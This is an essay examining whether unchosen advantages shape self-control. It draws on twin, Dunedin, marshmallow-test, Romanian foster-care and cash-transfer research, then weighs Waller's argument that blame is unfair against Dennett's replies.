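The heritability estimate for self-control depends on who rates the twins. It was 75% when parents rated them, 53% when twins rated themselves and 41% when researchers observed them. Parents may see identical twins as more alike than they are, so 75% could be too high. Twin studies also assume that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Critics reject this assumption, though Willems and colleagues think the evidence mostly supports it.

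Even if 60% is about right, genes may affect self-control partly by changing how other people treat a child. Willems and colleagues cite adoption studies which suggest that children who inherit problems with self-regulation provoke harsher treatment from their parents. If that treatment then makes their self-control worse, the damage will generally appear as a genetic effect in a twin study.

Genes also make it hard to interpret correlations between parenting and self-control. Teenagers who feel close to their families tend to have more self-control, but *Investigating the association between family connectedness and self-control in adolescence* reports that this closeness is 30 to 40% heritable. The same genes might make a teenager both easier to get on with and better at resisting impulses.

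In *Genetics, parenting, and family functioning* (2022), based on 3,354 people in a German twin study, Willems and colleagues found little sign that growing up in the same home makes twins alike in self-control. They warn that such findings are often misread as showing that upbringing hardly matters. Two children can experience the same parents differently, and any effect of that would make them less alike. Twin studies also cover only the range of homes in their samples, so if hardly any of the twins suffered severe neglect, the results are little guide to its effects.

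### Why 60% is not a share of anyone's choice

A heritability of 60% describes differences within a population, not the share of a person's decisions that genes determine. It can change without any change in how a particular person decides.

Suppose the self-control scores of the children in one town have a variance of 10, with 6 coming from genes and 4 from their environments. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, and this example assumes that the two parts add up. The town then gives all its children much more similar care and schooling.

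| | Variance from genes | Variance from environment | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 4 | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| After | 6 | 1 | 6 ÷ 7 = 86% |

Heritability has risen from 60% to 86%, but the children's genes have not changed. A girl whose care and schooling were already typical may behave exactly as she did before. If the town had instead raised every child's score by ten points, heritability would have stayed at 60%, even though the environment would have made a large difference to every child.

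The other 40% covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including illnesses, friends, accidents and measurement error. Treating this share as room for free will would also be a mistake. A hard determinist and a libertarian can both accept the figure, since it does not establish whether anyone could have acted otherwise.

### What childhood self-control predicts

Self-control matters more to the comparative claim if it makes a substantial difference to people's lives. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 children born in the city within a single year. Moffitt and Ross (2011), in *Comments on "Crime and the Family"*, summarise the results up to age 32, when 96% of those still living took part.

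The researchers combined reports from parents, teachers, trained observers and the children themselves, collected between the ages of three and eleven. Moffitt (2012), in *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation*, explains that a low score reflected a lasting pattern that several people had noticed in different settings. The researchers then divided the children into five equal groups. These are the adult outcomes for the groups with the lowest and highest scores:

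| Outcome | Lowest self-control | Highest self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | 43% | 13% |
| Low-status job | 46% | 24% |
| Several health problems | 27% | 11% |
| Dependence on several drugs | 10% | 3% |

Each step up in self-control went with better outcomes, so the pattern was not due only to a few very impulsive children. Adults who had scored low as children were also less likely to save, own a home or have a retirement plan, which is the study's most direct evidence about planning. Childhood self-control predicted adult money troubles better than either IQ or social class.

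The children with more self-control tended to come from better-off families and to have higher IQs. The links with adult health, money and crime remained after the researchers allowed for both, but families differ in many other ways. The team therefore studied 504 pairs of British same-sex fraternal twins. Observers rated each twin's self-control at the age of five. By twelve, the twin with the lower score was more likely to have started smoking, to be doing badly at school and to behave antisocially.

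This comparison rules out anything that affects both twins equally, such as their parents' income. It cannot rule out differences between the twins, since fraternal twins differ in many of their genes and may have different friends or illnesses. Moffitt says the team also adjusted for birth weight and intelligence, which makes some of these explanations less likely. The twin results are good evidence that self-control itself matters, though weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

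Duke University's *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011) reports that children whose self-control improved during the study did better as adults than their early scores predicted. But the study was observational, so whatever raised these children's self-control may also have helped them in other ways.

The Dunedin study is better evidence about what follows from self-control than about where it comes from. Ng-Knight and Schoon (2016), in *Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self-Control*, studied its origins in 18,552 British children born in 2000 and 2001. Several kinds of disadvantage, including having parents with little education, were each linked to lower self-control even after allowing for the others, which makes it less likely that a single kind explains the whole pattern. But parents with little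 education may also pass on genes that affect self-control, so the study cannot show how much the disadvantage itself lowered it.

### The marshmallow test

In the late 1960s Walter Mischel began testing young children at a nursery on the Stanford campus. A child could eat one treat now or get two by waiting alone with the treat in view. Years later, the children who had waited longer scored higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, with a correlation of 0.57 for mathematics. But this result came from only 35 children, in a community built around a leading university.

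In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) used a larger study of 918 American children, who took a seven-minute version of the test at the age of four and a half. They focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree. Among these children, the link between waiting and school achievement at fifteen was 0.24. It fell to 0.08 after the researchers allowed for family background, early abilities and the home, and to 0.05 after they also allowed for the child's other skills and behaviour at the time of the test. The last figure was not statistically different from zero.

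Most of the advantage at age fifteen went to children who had waited at least twenty seconds. Among these children, those who lasted the full seven minutes did no better than those who gave up sooner, after allowing for background. Waiting also had almost no connection with behaviour problems at that age.

Waiting time was also a weak predictor of adult outcomes. At 26, participants in this larger study who had waited longer as children had slightly more education and a lower body mass index, but both links mostly disappeared after accounting for background and early home environment. Waiting time did not predict their earnings, debts, drug use or contact with the police. A team that included Mischel also followed the original Stanford children into their forties. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *New study disavows marshmallow test's predictive powers*, waiting time predicted none of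 about a dozen outcomes, including wealth, smoking and procrastination.

These results are compatible with Dunedin's. A few minutes alone with a sweet is a much narrower measure than eight years of reports from several people, and broad ratings like Dunedin's did predict adult outcomes in the larger American study. A good home may also still make a difference. If good homes made children both more patient and better at school, adjusting for the home would weaken the link in this way. But the adjusted figures make it doubtful that teaching a four-year-old to wait for a marshmallow, and changing nothing else, would do much for her later in life.

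### Why groups can differ and still overlap

Watts and colleagues found that 68% of the children whose mothers had degrees waited the full seven minutes, compared with 45% of the other children. This is a substantial difference. But suppose we choose one child at random from each group and see who lasts the full time:

| Who waits seven minutes | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the graduate's child | 0.68 × 0.55 | 37% |
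| Only the other child | 0.32 × 0.45 | 14% |
| Both | 0.68 × 0.45 | 31% |
| Neither | 0.32 × 0.55 | 18% |

In almost half of the pairs, both children last or neither does. In one in seven pairs, only the child with the less educated mother lasts. Someone who assumed the graduate's child was more patient would often be wrong.

The same is true of scores that form a bell curve. The two groups waited an average of 4.0 and 5.4 minutes, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average). If two groups with equally spread bell curves differ by that much, a random member of the higher group will score higher than a random member of the lower one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

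Outcomes overlap even between the children with the most and the least self-control. In the Dunedin study, 57% of the children with the lowest self-control reached adulthood without a criminal conviction. An employer who knew only about Anna's and Mark's childhoods could guess slightly better than chance which of the two clerks had more self-control, but would need to know them to be confident.

### Children who left institutions

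The best causal evidence about care comes from Romania, where many young children lived in institutions with very little individual attention. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which from 2001 recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. Researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families the project had found and trained. They also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

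Because a draw decided which of the 136 children went into foster care, later differences between those children and the rest are good evidence of what foster care did. The comparison with the 72 children raised in families is weaker, because children who end up in institutions may differ from others even before birth. The researchers agreed not to interfere with where the children lived afterwards, and some who were not drawn for foster care later left their institutions, so the trial probably understates the difference between a family and an institution.

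Foster care helped, but the children did not catch up completely. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the foster children's cognitive scores had improved by about age four but remained well below those of the family children. At sixteen, the foster children were less irritable than those who had stayed in institutional care, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*.

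The results for executive function are more mixed. In *Psychosocial deprivation, executive functions, and the emergence of socio-emotional behavior problems*, McDermott, Troller-Renfree and colleagues (2013) tested the children at eight. Those who had lived in institutions were worse at holding back a wrong response, but recordings of brain activity suggested that foster care had improved how they monitored their own mistakes. In *Reduced Working Memory Mediates the Link between Early Institutional Rearing and Symptoms*, Tibu, Sheridan and colleagues (2016) studied the children at twelve. They note that poor executive function often persists after care improves, and they link weaker working memory to symptoms of ADHD (a disorder of attention and impulse control), which are common in these children.

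Another study followed 165 Romanian children adopted by British families. The study was not randomized, but according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, the children had entered institutions very early, and almost no child left until the government fell in 1989. Healthier children are therefore unlikely to have simply left sooner. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution often had lasting problems, including ADHD-like difficulties, despite growing up in fairly comfortable homes. Those who had spent less time there were largely unaffected, according to *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*.

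The age at which children enter an institution may matter as well as how long they stay. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* compared 130 children. Those who entered an institution at about seven months, on average, had the lowest scores for inhibitory control and working memory. Those who entered at about four years did not differ significantly from children who had never lived in one. However, the groups were small, with only 29 children in the later-entry group, and the early and late entrants may have had different lives beforehand.

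Recovery also varies widely. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) found that adoptees who had received psychological treatment or special help at school tended to improve more, even after accounting for how long they had spent in institutions. The help may explain the improvement, though families who found it may have differed in other ways.

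Severe neglect in early life can therefore damage capacities that people later use to make choices. The effects of milder and more common disadvantages are much less clear. A boy like Mark, who moves between foster homes, has had a worse start than Anna, but not the severe neglect examined in these studies. If children with less than six months of severe deprivation mostly recovered, we cannot assume that each small disadvantage does proportionately small harm.

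### Preschool and money

Preschool programmes offer evidence about less extreme differences. Moffitt and Ross describe American programmes for poor children in the 1960s that failed to raise IQ permanently but reduced later delinquency, teenage pregnancy and absence from work. In one, the Perry Preschool in Michigan, researchers assigned children at random, and those who attended later earned more and committed fewer crimes. Much of the benefit seems to have come from better behaviour in childhood. This suggests that good preschool can improve something close to self-control, though the programme was small and gave very poor children far more help than an ordinary nursery does.

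Baby's First Years tests the effect of money more directly. The trial, described in *Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health*, recruited American mothers with incomes below the poverty line shortly after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019. It randomly assigned them to receive either $333 or $20 a month, to spend as they liked.

After four years, the trial found no statistically significant effect on the children's language, executive function, or social and emotional problems. This is the most relevant result for the claim that money improves the capacities used in choosing, and it did not bear out the expectation that a few hundred dollars a month would do so by age four. It does not show that growing up poor is harmless, because most of the families remained far from well off. Both groups also received other government payments during the pandemic, which may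 have made the difference between them matter less.

The latest results are in *Effects of a randomized controlled trial of unconditional cash transfers* (2026), which examined chemical marks on DNA that researchers use to estimate how fast a body is ageing. By this estimate, the larger payments slowed ageing in children but not in their mothers. The effect on a similar marker of cognitive ability was inconclusive. Slower ageing may improve the children's health later, but it does not yet show whether they will be better at planning.

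Money seems to help children slightly more in poorer countries. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies testing effects of cash transfers* (2026) found small improvements in children's cognitive and language skills after an average of 3.6 years. The improvement in social and emotional skills, which are closer to self-control, was not statistically significant. Larger payments relative to income were associated with larger benefits. Money also improved cognitive skills more when programmes added sessions in which parents and children played together than when they only gave parents information, so part of the benefit may depend on what parents do with their children.

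### Whether money worries use up attention

A shortage of money might affect how well an adult thinks at the time, even if extra money does little for a child's development. Anandi Mani and colleagues proposed this in 2013. In one experiment, they asked American shoppers how they would pay for a car repair. Poorer shoppers did worse on reasoning tests after thinking about an expensive repair than after thinking about a cheap one, while richer shoppers did about equally well either way. In another study, Indian sugar-cane farmers did worse before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it.

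Comparing the same farmers at two times avoids the objection that richer people may be better at tests, though other things besides income may have changed between the seasons. Dang, Xiao and Dewitte (2015) explain in *"Poverty impedes cognitive function" and "The poor's poor mental power"* that Mani and colleagues blamed distraction. Working memory is limited, so someone preoccupied with bills has less of it for other problems. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (2026) distinguishes this idea from the idea that people who are short of money concentrate on managing it and overlook other things, such as the interest rate on a loan.

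Later experiments have given inconsistent results. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026) reports an experiment in rural parts of two Chinese provinces, in which some participants thought about urgent financial needs before a twelve-question reasoning test, while others were given an easier scenario. In Yunnan, the first group averaged 54.6% and the second 61.5%. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was a drop of 8.4 percentage points. In Shaanxi, the averages were 60.2% and 58.4%, which was not a meaningful difference. The effect did not depend on participants' income in either province, although the theory suggests it should be larger for poorer people.

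*From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (2026) says that recent reviews have found the wider research on scarcity and decisions inconsistent too. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* (2025) says that no theory yet explains when reminders of money problems do harm, or to whom. It is reasonable to conclude that money worries can sometimes make people think less well, but not to assume that being poor has this effect on a particular person at a particular time.

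If the effect is real, it should fade when the worry does, unlike damage done in childhood. It might also have affected both clerks, because Anna and Mark were each a month behind with the rent. Anna may have worried less, though, because her sister would have lent her the money.

### Whether low confidence is a mistake

Surveys generally find that people with less money and education feel less in control of their lives. This could mean that a poor start leaves people with too little faith in themselves. It could also mean that they have noticed that much of what happens to them is outside their control.

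An experiment with three- and four-year-olds shows how the second explanation might work. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, some children saw commitments broken before they took a marshmallow test that lasted up to fifteen minutes. On average, children in the ordinary condition waited 734 seconds, those who had seen commitments broken with bad results waited 535, and those who had seen commitments broken with good results waited 394. The children presumably had much the same capacity for self-control in every condition, since only their recent experience differed.

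Taking a smaller reward now instead of waiting for a larger one can be sensible if promises are unreliable. For example, a child might have one sweet and an adult's promise of a second if she waits to eat it. If the adult breaks the promise, she ends up with none, because her older brother will take the first sweet while she waits. If the probability that the adult keeps the promise is p, waiting brings 2p sweets on average and eating now brings one, so waiting is better only if p is more than one half. A child whose family keeps four promises out of ten should eat the sweet, and an observer might wrongly conclude that she lacks self-control.

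The experiment shows that a short wait can reflect what a child expects as well as how much self-control she has. It does not show that poor children wait less because of what they expect, since it lasted only a few minutes and did not compare children from different social classes. Still, different expectations could explain some of the gap between the two groups of children that Watts and colleagues studied.

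An accurate expectation can also become outdated. Someone who grew up among broken promises may keep distrusting every plan after moving to a place where plans usually work, and may never discover the change because she no longer tries. Asking people how much control they feel cannot show whether their expectations are accurate or outdated. Researchers would need to compare those expectations with how often people's plans succeed, or make people's prospects more reliable and see whether their confidence rises.

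### Which advantages make a demonstrated difference

Of the advantages people have before they can choose anything, family care instead of a neglectful institution has the clearest demonstrated effect on later capacities, because the Bucharest researchers assigned it at random. Unless the assumptions behind twin studies are badly wrong, genes almost certainly matter too, but we know little about how they affect self-control. Intensive preschool for very poor children has improved their later behaviour. Cash payments have had small effects on thinking skills in poorer countries, but in the United States four years of modest payments produced no detectable improvement in executive function.

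The early advantages that separate most people, such as educated parents or a calm and prosperous home, often correlate with self-control, but there is little proof that they cause it. They may well strengthen self-control, though genes that parents and children share could explain part of the correlation, and nobody has shown how large a part.

This supports the general premise that some unchosen advantages affect the capacities people use to make choices, but not the assumption that someone from a poor home must have less self-control than someone from a rich one. The argument that money gives people more agency also doesn't depend on money improving their self-control. A loan from her sister would have paid Anna's rent even if it hadn't made her better at planning.

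## Whether unequal starting points make blame unfair

Anna and Mark both took the money, but often the person with more advantages behaves well and the person with fewer behaves badly, and people praise the first and blame the second. Bruce Waller argues that this is unfair because the difference between them is due to luck. He calls this the comparative unfairness argument, and it connects the two claims about agency and blame more directly than any other argument.

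### Karen and Louise

In *The Basic Argument against Moral Responsibility*, Waller imagines two women, Karen and Louise, whose supervisor is about to make an openly racist hiring decision. A strong objection would probably stop it but would also damage the objector's career. Both women are intelligent, competent and ambitious, and both find racism repulsive. Karen objects, but Louise goes along with the decision.

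Waller does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Karen acted well and Louise acted badly.
2. The explanation for this difference must be chance, a miracle, their situations or their characters.
3. Miracles do not happen, and neither woman ultimately controlled chance, her situation or the causes of her character.
4. So the difference between their acts comes from causes that neither woman ultimately controlled.
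5. It is unfair to praise and reward one person, and blame and punish another, for a difference that neither ultimately controlled.
6. Therefore, it is unfair to praise and reward Karen and to blame and punish Louise.

Waller thinks the same reasoning applies to any two people who act differently, and concludes that nobody deserves praise or blame.

If chance explains the difference, Louise might just as easily be the one who objects tomorrow. Karen's objection then looks like luck rather than something she can take credit for. Waller uses "miracle" to mean a choice that a person originates without any natural cause. He says miracles can "explain" anything, but only for someone willing to give up scientific explanation.

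Their situations might also have differed in some small way. Waller cites an experiment in which people told to hurry were less likely to stop and help someone in distress. If Karen would have kept quiet in Louise's situation, and Louise would have spoken up in Karen's, something neither of them chose made the difference.

That leaves differences in character. Karen may be more reflective than Louise, or more confident that an objection will work, and she may even have worked hard to become so. But Waller argues that her ability to improve herself came from earlier advantages she did not choose.

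Waller thinks that past experience also shapes the capacity for effort, so Louise may not have been able to try harder. Someone whose early efforts all failed, or met with ridicule, will probably have little of this capacity as an adult. He says that such a person can no more choose to make a sustained effort than an untrained person can choose to be a good marathon runner.

Many compatibilists can accept the first four steps, so the argument depends on the fifth. In a 2012 review of Waller's *Against Moral Responsibility*, Neil Levy, who also rejects moral responsibility, complains that Waller never gives a sustained account of why blame is unfair. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions offers on Waller's behalf the principle that two people should receive different outcomes only if they had an equal opportunity to achieve them. Its author finds this more compelling than the idea that people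 must create themselves to be responsible, but cannot say why.

The principle is too strong if it covers every difference in outcome. A hospital should hire the better surgeon even if the other candidate went to a worse school. But the hospital can justify this by the benefit to patients, without claiming that the better surgeon deserves the job regardless of any good she will do. Waller objects only to treating people differently because they deserve it in that sense.

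### How a small difference can grow

Karen and Louise are already adults, so Waller also describes how such a difference might begin in childhood. Benji is the twin brother of Betty, the six-year-old in Alfred Mele's example who got over her fear of the basement by visiting it. Benji shares her fear and also thinks it childish, but he is slightly less confident. He remembers that his careful plan to reach the cookie jar by standing on a chair ended badly. So he decides to wait until he grows out of the fear.

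Betty's success makes her more confident, while Benji becomes less confident. Betty enjoys thinking problems through, whereas Benji prefers to decide quickly. Waller cites research suggesting that people who prefer to decide quickly are more likely to be dogmatic and to avoid information that conflicts with their beliefs.

Twenty years later, both twins belong to the privileged race in a racist society. They have absorbed its values but have begun to question them. Betty changes her views and becomes a civil rights campaigner. Benji knows that his racism is wrong but thinks he cannot change, because he has not even managed to quit smoking.

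Daniel Dennett argued in 1984 that people are responsible for their characters much as manufacturers are responsible for their products. Waller replies with the example of two makers, Jan and Kate. Jan's product is better, but she also had better materials, tools and working space. Waller thinks it would be unfair to reward Jan and punish Kate for the difference. In the same way, Betty had more to work with than Benji.

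Waller invented the twins, and he chose the details so that each difference would lead to a larger one. A boy like Benji might instead meet a patient teacher, or become so tired of being afraid that he goes downstairs. The story shows how a small, unchosen difference could decide which twin remains a racist, but not how often this happens.

### Free will without blame

Waller thinks that Benji, like Betty, has free will. Both twins consider their options and act on their own values, though Betty does this better. Both also have take-charge responsibility for their own lives. Benji exercises it less effectively, but he would deeply resent Betty trying to run his life.

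Waller agrees with compatibilists that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and with their opponents that moral responsibility cannot. Dennett (2012) observes in *Dennett Review of "Against Moral Responsibility"* that both views are popular but philosophers rarely hold them together.

Waller accepts that most wrongdoers lack the ordinary excuses, such as having been deluded or acting under threat. According to Clark, in *Singling Out the Agent*, Waller explicitly rejects the view that everyone has such an excuse, which he calls "excuse-extensionism". Benji is a competent adult, and Waller claims that blaming competent adults is unfair too.

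Other sceptics think Waller should give up free will as well as moral responsibility. Lake's *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility* introduces a symposium in which Gregg Caruso argues that "free will" should mean the control a person needs to deserve blame. Levy suspects Waller of changing the subject. Waller uses "alternatives" to mean a rich range of options, so in his sense a slave has no alternatives. But the traditional question is whether people can choose between the options they have, however poor, and a slave might be able to do that.

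These disputes are partly about words, but Levy also presents Waller with a dilemma. If Benji's control over his life is not very impressive, it is hard to see why anyone should care about it, and if it is impressive, it is hard to see why it isn't enough to make him responsible.

Waller reasonably answers that people value control for what it lets them do. They would rather run their own lives badly than have someone else run them well. This preference is a reason to let Benji make his own decisions, but not a reason to think he deserves to suffer if he makes bad ones. Still, Levy is right that Waller needs to give compatibilists an argument. They think blame is fair when a competent person knowingly does wrong, and explaining how Benji became less capable than Betty is not enough to refute them.

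### Dennett's threshold

Dennett accepts that luck gives some people a much better start than others, but he thinks a society can fairly ignore many of the resulting differences. His example is the driving age, which is sixteen in most American states. He considers this rule arbitrary but fair, even though some fifteen-year-olds would drive more safely than some adults and states do not assess each applicant's maturity.

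He proposes a similar threshold for moral responsibility. Adults who reach a certain level of competence count as responsible, and nobody measures the differences that remain among them. He grants that people are lucky to reach this level and are not responsible for reaching it, but he holds that they are then responsible for what they do. Karen, Louise and both adult twins would qualify.

Dennett later called those who qualify the "Moral Agents Club". Why Evolution Is True's *Short take on a book* (2021) objects that nobody chooses whether to be a member. Dennett had already conceded this, and it does not obviously make blame unfair. Someone who was lucky to learn to drive can still be the right person to fine for speeding.

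The comparison with driving has a more serious weakness. A driving age settles who may drive, but it does not imply that everyone over sixteen drives equally well. Similarly, a threshold might settle who can be blamed at all without showing that everyone above it deserves the same blame for the same act. We also have much more reason to look closely at individuals when judging responsibility, because a mature fifteen-year-old only has to wait a few months for a licence, whereas someone barely above the threshold of responsibility may go to prison for years.

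Waller's own objection is that Dennett's threshold works for take-charge responsibility but not for blame. People above a certain level of competence can run their own lives and benefit from doing so, even though some do it better than others. Waller denies that being in charge makes them deserve blame for how their lives go.

Dennett replies that he is not confusing the two. He agrees that the traditional idea of desert, which he calls guilt in the eyes of God, "has got to go", and he wants something like take-charge responsibility to replace it. He would keep blame and punishment because they make a secure and civil society possible.

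Dennett and Waller agree that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, that is, regardless of any good the blame does. They disagree about whether to keep the word "deserve" for a system justified by its benefits. Tom Clark, who sides with Waller, thinks the word misleads people into believing that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself. The more substantial question is whether such a system treats people like Louise and Benji fairly.

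### Whether blame is like a fair game

Dennett argues that blame can be fair even when people have unequal starting points, and compares it to the rules of a sport. In baseball, a ball hit 350 feet may count as a home run when one hit 348 feet does not. Nothing in nature makes those two feet important. Dennett thinks the rule is fair because the people likely to play have negotiated it and can change it.

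He sees blame and punishment as rules like those of a contract. Someone who signs a contract accepts a penalty for breaking it, and legal enforcement if they refuse to pay. In return, they can rely on other people's promises. He thinks anyone who dislikes this bargain can opt out by living alone on an island and fishing.

Waller had already argued in his book that consent does not make a game fair. If you agree to play tennis in oversized combat boots that weigh ten pounds each, while your opponent wears tennis shoes, the match is still unfair. Dennett admits this, but says that when almost everybody agrees to play a game, its rules are probably about as fair as anyone could make them.

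Waller answers him in Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"* (2012) that a person who dislikes football can take up backgammon, but there is no other society to join. Those who refuse to take part lose other people's company, and also their respect, since everyone else will think them demented. Waller therefore finds it unsurprising that even people the system treats terribly want to stay in it. Clark adds that, unlike life, sports usually match players of similar ability and start each season from zero.

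When people would lose this much by leaving, their staying is only weak evidence that the rules are fair. But it doesn't follow that the rules are unfair. Dennett could give up the appeal to consent and argue that Louise and Benji are themselves better off in a society where people answer for breaking promises. This is a good reason to have some rules and penalties, but it doesn't settle how severe they should be, or whether someone who started with fewer advantages should face the same ones.

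Waller also worries about the effects of settling for a system that is merely "fair enough", which is how he understands Dennett's position. He thinks most people are uncomfortable benefiting from a system that treats others unfairly, so they persuade themselves that everyone gets what they deserve and stop asking why some people behave badly. This may well happen, but it isn't inevitable, since a society can blame burglars and still study what leads people to burglary.

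### Whether luck averages out

Dennett also argues that the system is fair because luck averages out in the long run. He compares life to a marathon, in which a small head start matters little because so much else can happen along the way. Waller finds this absurd because people with an early advantage tend to use it to gain more advantages.

In his review, Dennett responds by imagining a population of 300 million people. For 3 million of them, early good or bad luck snowballs, as it does for Betty and Benji. Among the other 297 million, deprived childhoods lead to happy outcomes as often as not, and just as many privileged childhoods end badly.

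Dennett does not say how many of the childhoods are deprived. Suppose that half are, and that the snowballing cases divide equally between good and bad luck. His population then looks like this:

| Childhood | Turn out well | Turn out badly | Share who turn out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged (150 million) | 75.75 million | 74.25 million | 50.5% |
| Deprived (150 million) | 74.25 million | 75.75 million | 49.5% |

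Waller could find millions of real people like Betty and Benji in this population, even though a person's childhood would make almost no difference to their chances. Dennett claims only that something like this is possible, but he thinks society pushes in this direction. Parents who know that others will hold their children responsible have a strong reason to bring them up well, and schools step in when a child is going wrong.

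Waller thinks that early gaps between people mostly grow, and Dennett thinks that they mostly shrink. Suppose Betty is five points ahead of Benji at the age of six, on an invented scale. If the gap grows by a tenth each year, it will be about 34 points when they are 26. If teachers and parents help Benji enough to shrink it by a tenth each year, it will be less than one point. Research could investigate whether such gaps mostly grow or shrink.

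In *Where is the Land of Opportunity?*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014) compared the incomes of American parents and children, using records on more than 40 million children and their parents. They ranked each generation by income from 0 to 100. On average, children whose parents ranked ten places higher ended up 3.4 places higher. If the ranks are related in the usual bell-curve way, about 62% of children from the richer half of families end up in the richer half of their own generation, compared with about 38% from the poorer half. In Dennett's imaginary population, the corresponding figures are 50.5% and 49.5%.

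How far luck averages out also depends on where people grow up. Chetty and colleagues found that 4.4% of children from the poorest fifth of families in Charlotte, North Carolina, reached the richest fifth of the country, compared with 12.9% in San Jose, California. If parents' income made no difference anywhere, the figure would be about 20%.

How much children gain from their parents' rank also depends on when they grow up. Davis and Mazumder (2026) found that the gain for each ten places of parental rank rose from 2.5 places among Americans born around 1950 to 3.6 among those born around 1960. Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Mobility*, found little change among children born between 1971 and 1993. So if luck does average out, the degree varies by place and generation.

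The link between parents' and children's incomes may also be stronger than most studies suggest. Researchers often see people's incomes for only a few years, which is a poor guide to lifetime income. *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures* (Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) develops a way to correct for this and applies it to Americans born between 1954 and 1977. It estimates that parents with 10% more lifetime income have children with about 6.4% more, compared with 4.1% to 5.4% under existing methods.

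These results are strong evidence against the idea that a person's start makes almost no difference to their income. They do not show whether luck averages out in the way that matters for blame, because income is a poor measure of how well people behave. A banker's daughter can become a rich fraudster, for example. A parent's rank also accounts for only about 12% of the variation in children's ranks (0.34 squared). The other 88% includes later luck, other unchosen advantages and people's own decisions, which can't be separated using income records.

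Criminal convictions are closer to what people blame one another for. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2016), in *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population*, followed 940 members of the Dunedin study, the New Zealand project that linked childhood self-control to adult outcomes. They looked at eight costly outcomes up to the age of 38, including crime, welfare benefits, smoking and nights in hospital. For each outcome, they identified the fifth of the group who accounted for most of the total. They then counted how many of these high-cost groups each person belonged to, and compared the result with what they would expect if the eight outcomes were unrelated:

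| High-cost groups a person belonged to | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 284 |
| One or two | 592 | 449 |
| Three or four | 183 | 135 |
| Five or more | 10 | 72 |

Far more people than chance would predict had either none of these problems or a great many. The 207 people who belonged to at least three groups made up 22% of the total but had 81% of the criminal convictions and received 66% of the welfare benefits. *Clustering of health, crime and social-welfare inequality in 4 million citizens* (Richmond-Rakerd, D'Souza and colleagues, 2020) found that such problems also cluster in the same people across New Zealand and in Denmark.

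Caspi and colleagues could also predict much of this from childhood. They used family poverty, maltreatment, IQ and self-control to distinguish people who later belonged to at least three high-cost groups from people who belonged to none. Given one person of each kind, their model correctly told which was which 87% of the time. When they used a 45-minute examination at age three instead, it was right 79% of the time.

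This is impressive but easy to overstate. The comparison leaves out the 449 people who belonged to one or two groups, almost half the total. The model also used each person's sex and time spent abroad, which contributed to its accuracy. For injury claims, the model's predictions were still correct 74% of the time, even though the childhood measures made little difference.

The Dunedin results fit Waller's picture of accumulating disadvantage better than Dennett's invented figures, but they do not prove Waller right. The researchers studied one group of people from one city and made no claim about what caused the outcomes. People usually don't deserve blame for several of those outcomes, such as nights in hospital. Caspi and colleagues write that there is "no merit in blaming the victim" for costs that follow from childhood disadvantage. That is a moral judgement, and accurate predictions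 cannot establish it without a premise about when blame is fair.

Even if luck averaged out perfectly, that would not answer Waller, because Dennett averages it across different people. In Dennett's population, half of the ordinary deprived children turn out well and half turn out badly, but something must explain which half a particular child ends up in. Waller would apply his four explanations again to that difference. If a fair coin decides which of two people goes to prison, the loser does not deserve to go, even though both had the same chance.

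### Whether Waller has anything better to offer

Dennett's most practical objection is that Waller wants to abolish the system of blame without a workable replacement. Waller admires the "no-blame" approach in air traffic control and medicine, where people report their mistakes more honestly if they will not be punished. Dennett thinks this works only because the threat of blame remains in the background. A doctor who knew he would never face consequences could hide the evidence of his incompetence and refuse to attend a hearing.

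Waller frankly admits this in the exchange with Clark and Dennett, writing, "I don't have such a system to offer." He agrees that the promising experiments still rely on the possibility of punishment, but he does not think philosophers should be expected to design the alternative alone. He hopes that if people recognise that the present system is unfair, psychologists, criminologists and others will work towards a better one.

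Dennett's objection is a strong reason not to abolish blame immediately, but it does not show that blame is fair. A hospital with too few kidneys has to turn some patients away, even though none of them deserves it. To argue from unfairness to abolition, Waller must also show that people would be better off without blame. Dennett doubts this because he thinks the prospect of blame makes parents put more effort into raising their children.

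### Less blame or none

Someone persuaded by Waller's examples might still want to blame people less, or more selectively, instead of giving up blame. Saul Smilansky defends such a view in a 2012 review, also titled *Against Moral Responsibility*. He imagines a restaurant where a baby is screaming at the next table. Nobody can blame the baby, but its parents can take it outside, and they deserve some resentful looks if they don't. A waiter who ignores his customers for no good reason can likewise expect a smaller tip.

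Smilansky thinks that if adults can take charge of their own lives, as Waller says, others can hold them to account in these mild ways. Neither requires them to have created themselves. But he thinks that some injustice remains, because nobody ultimately controls the sources of their character, and that this injustice becomes a serious moral problem when the penalty is severe. A life sentence does far more harm to someone who was unlucky in their upbringing than a resentful look does.

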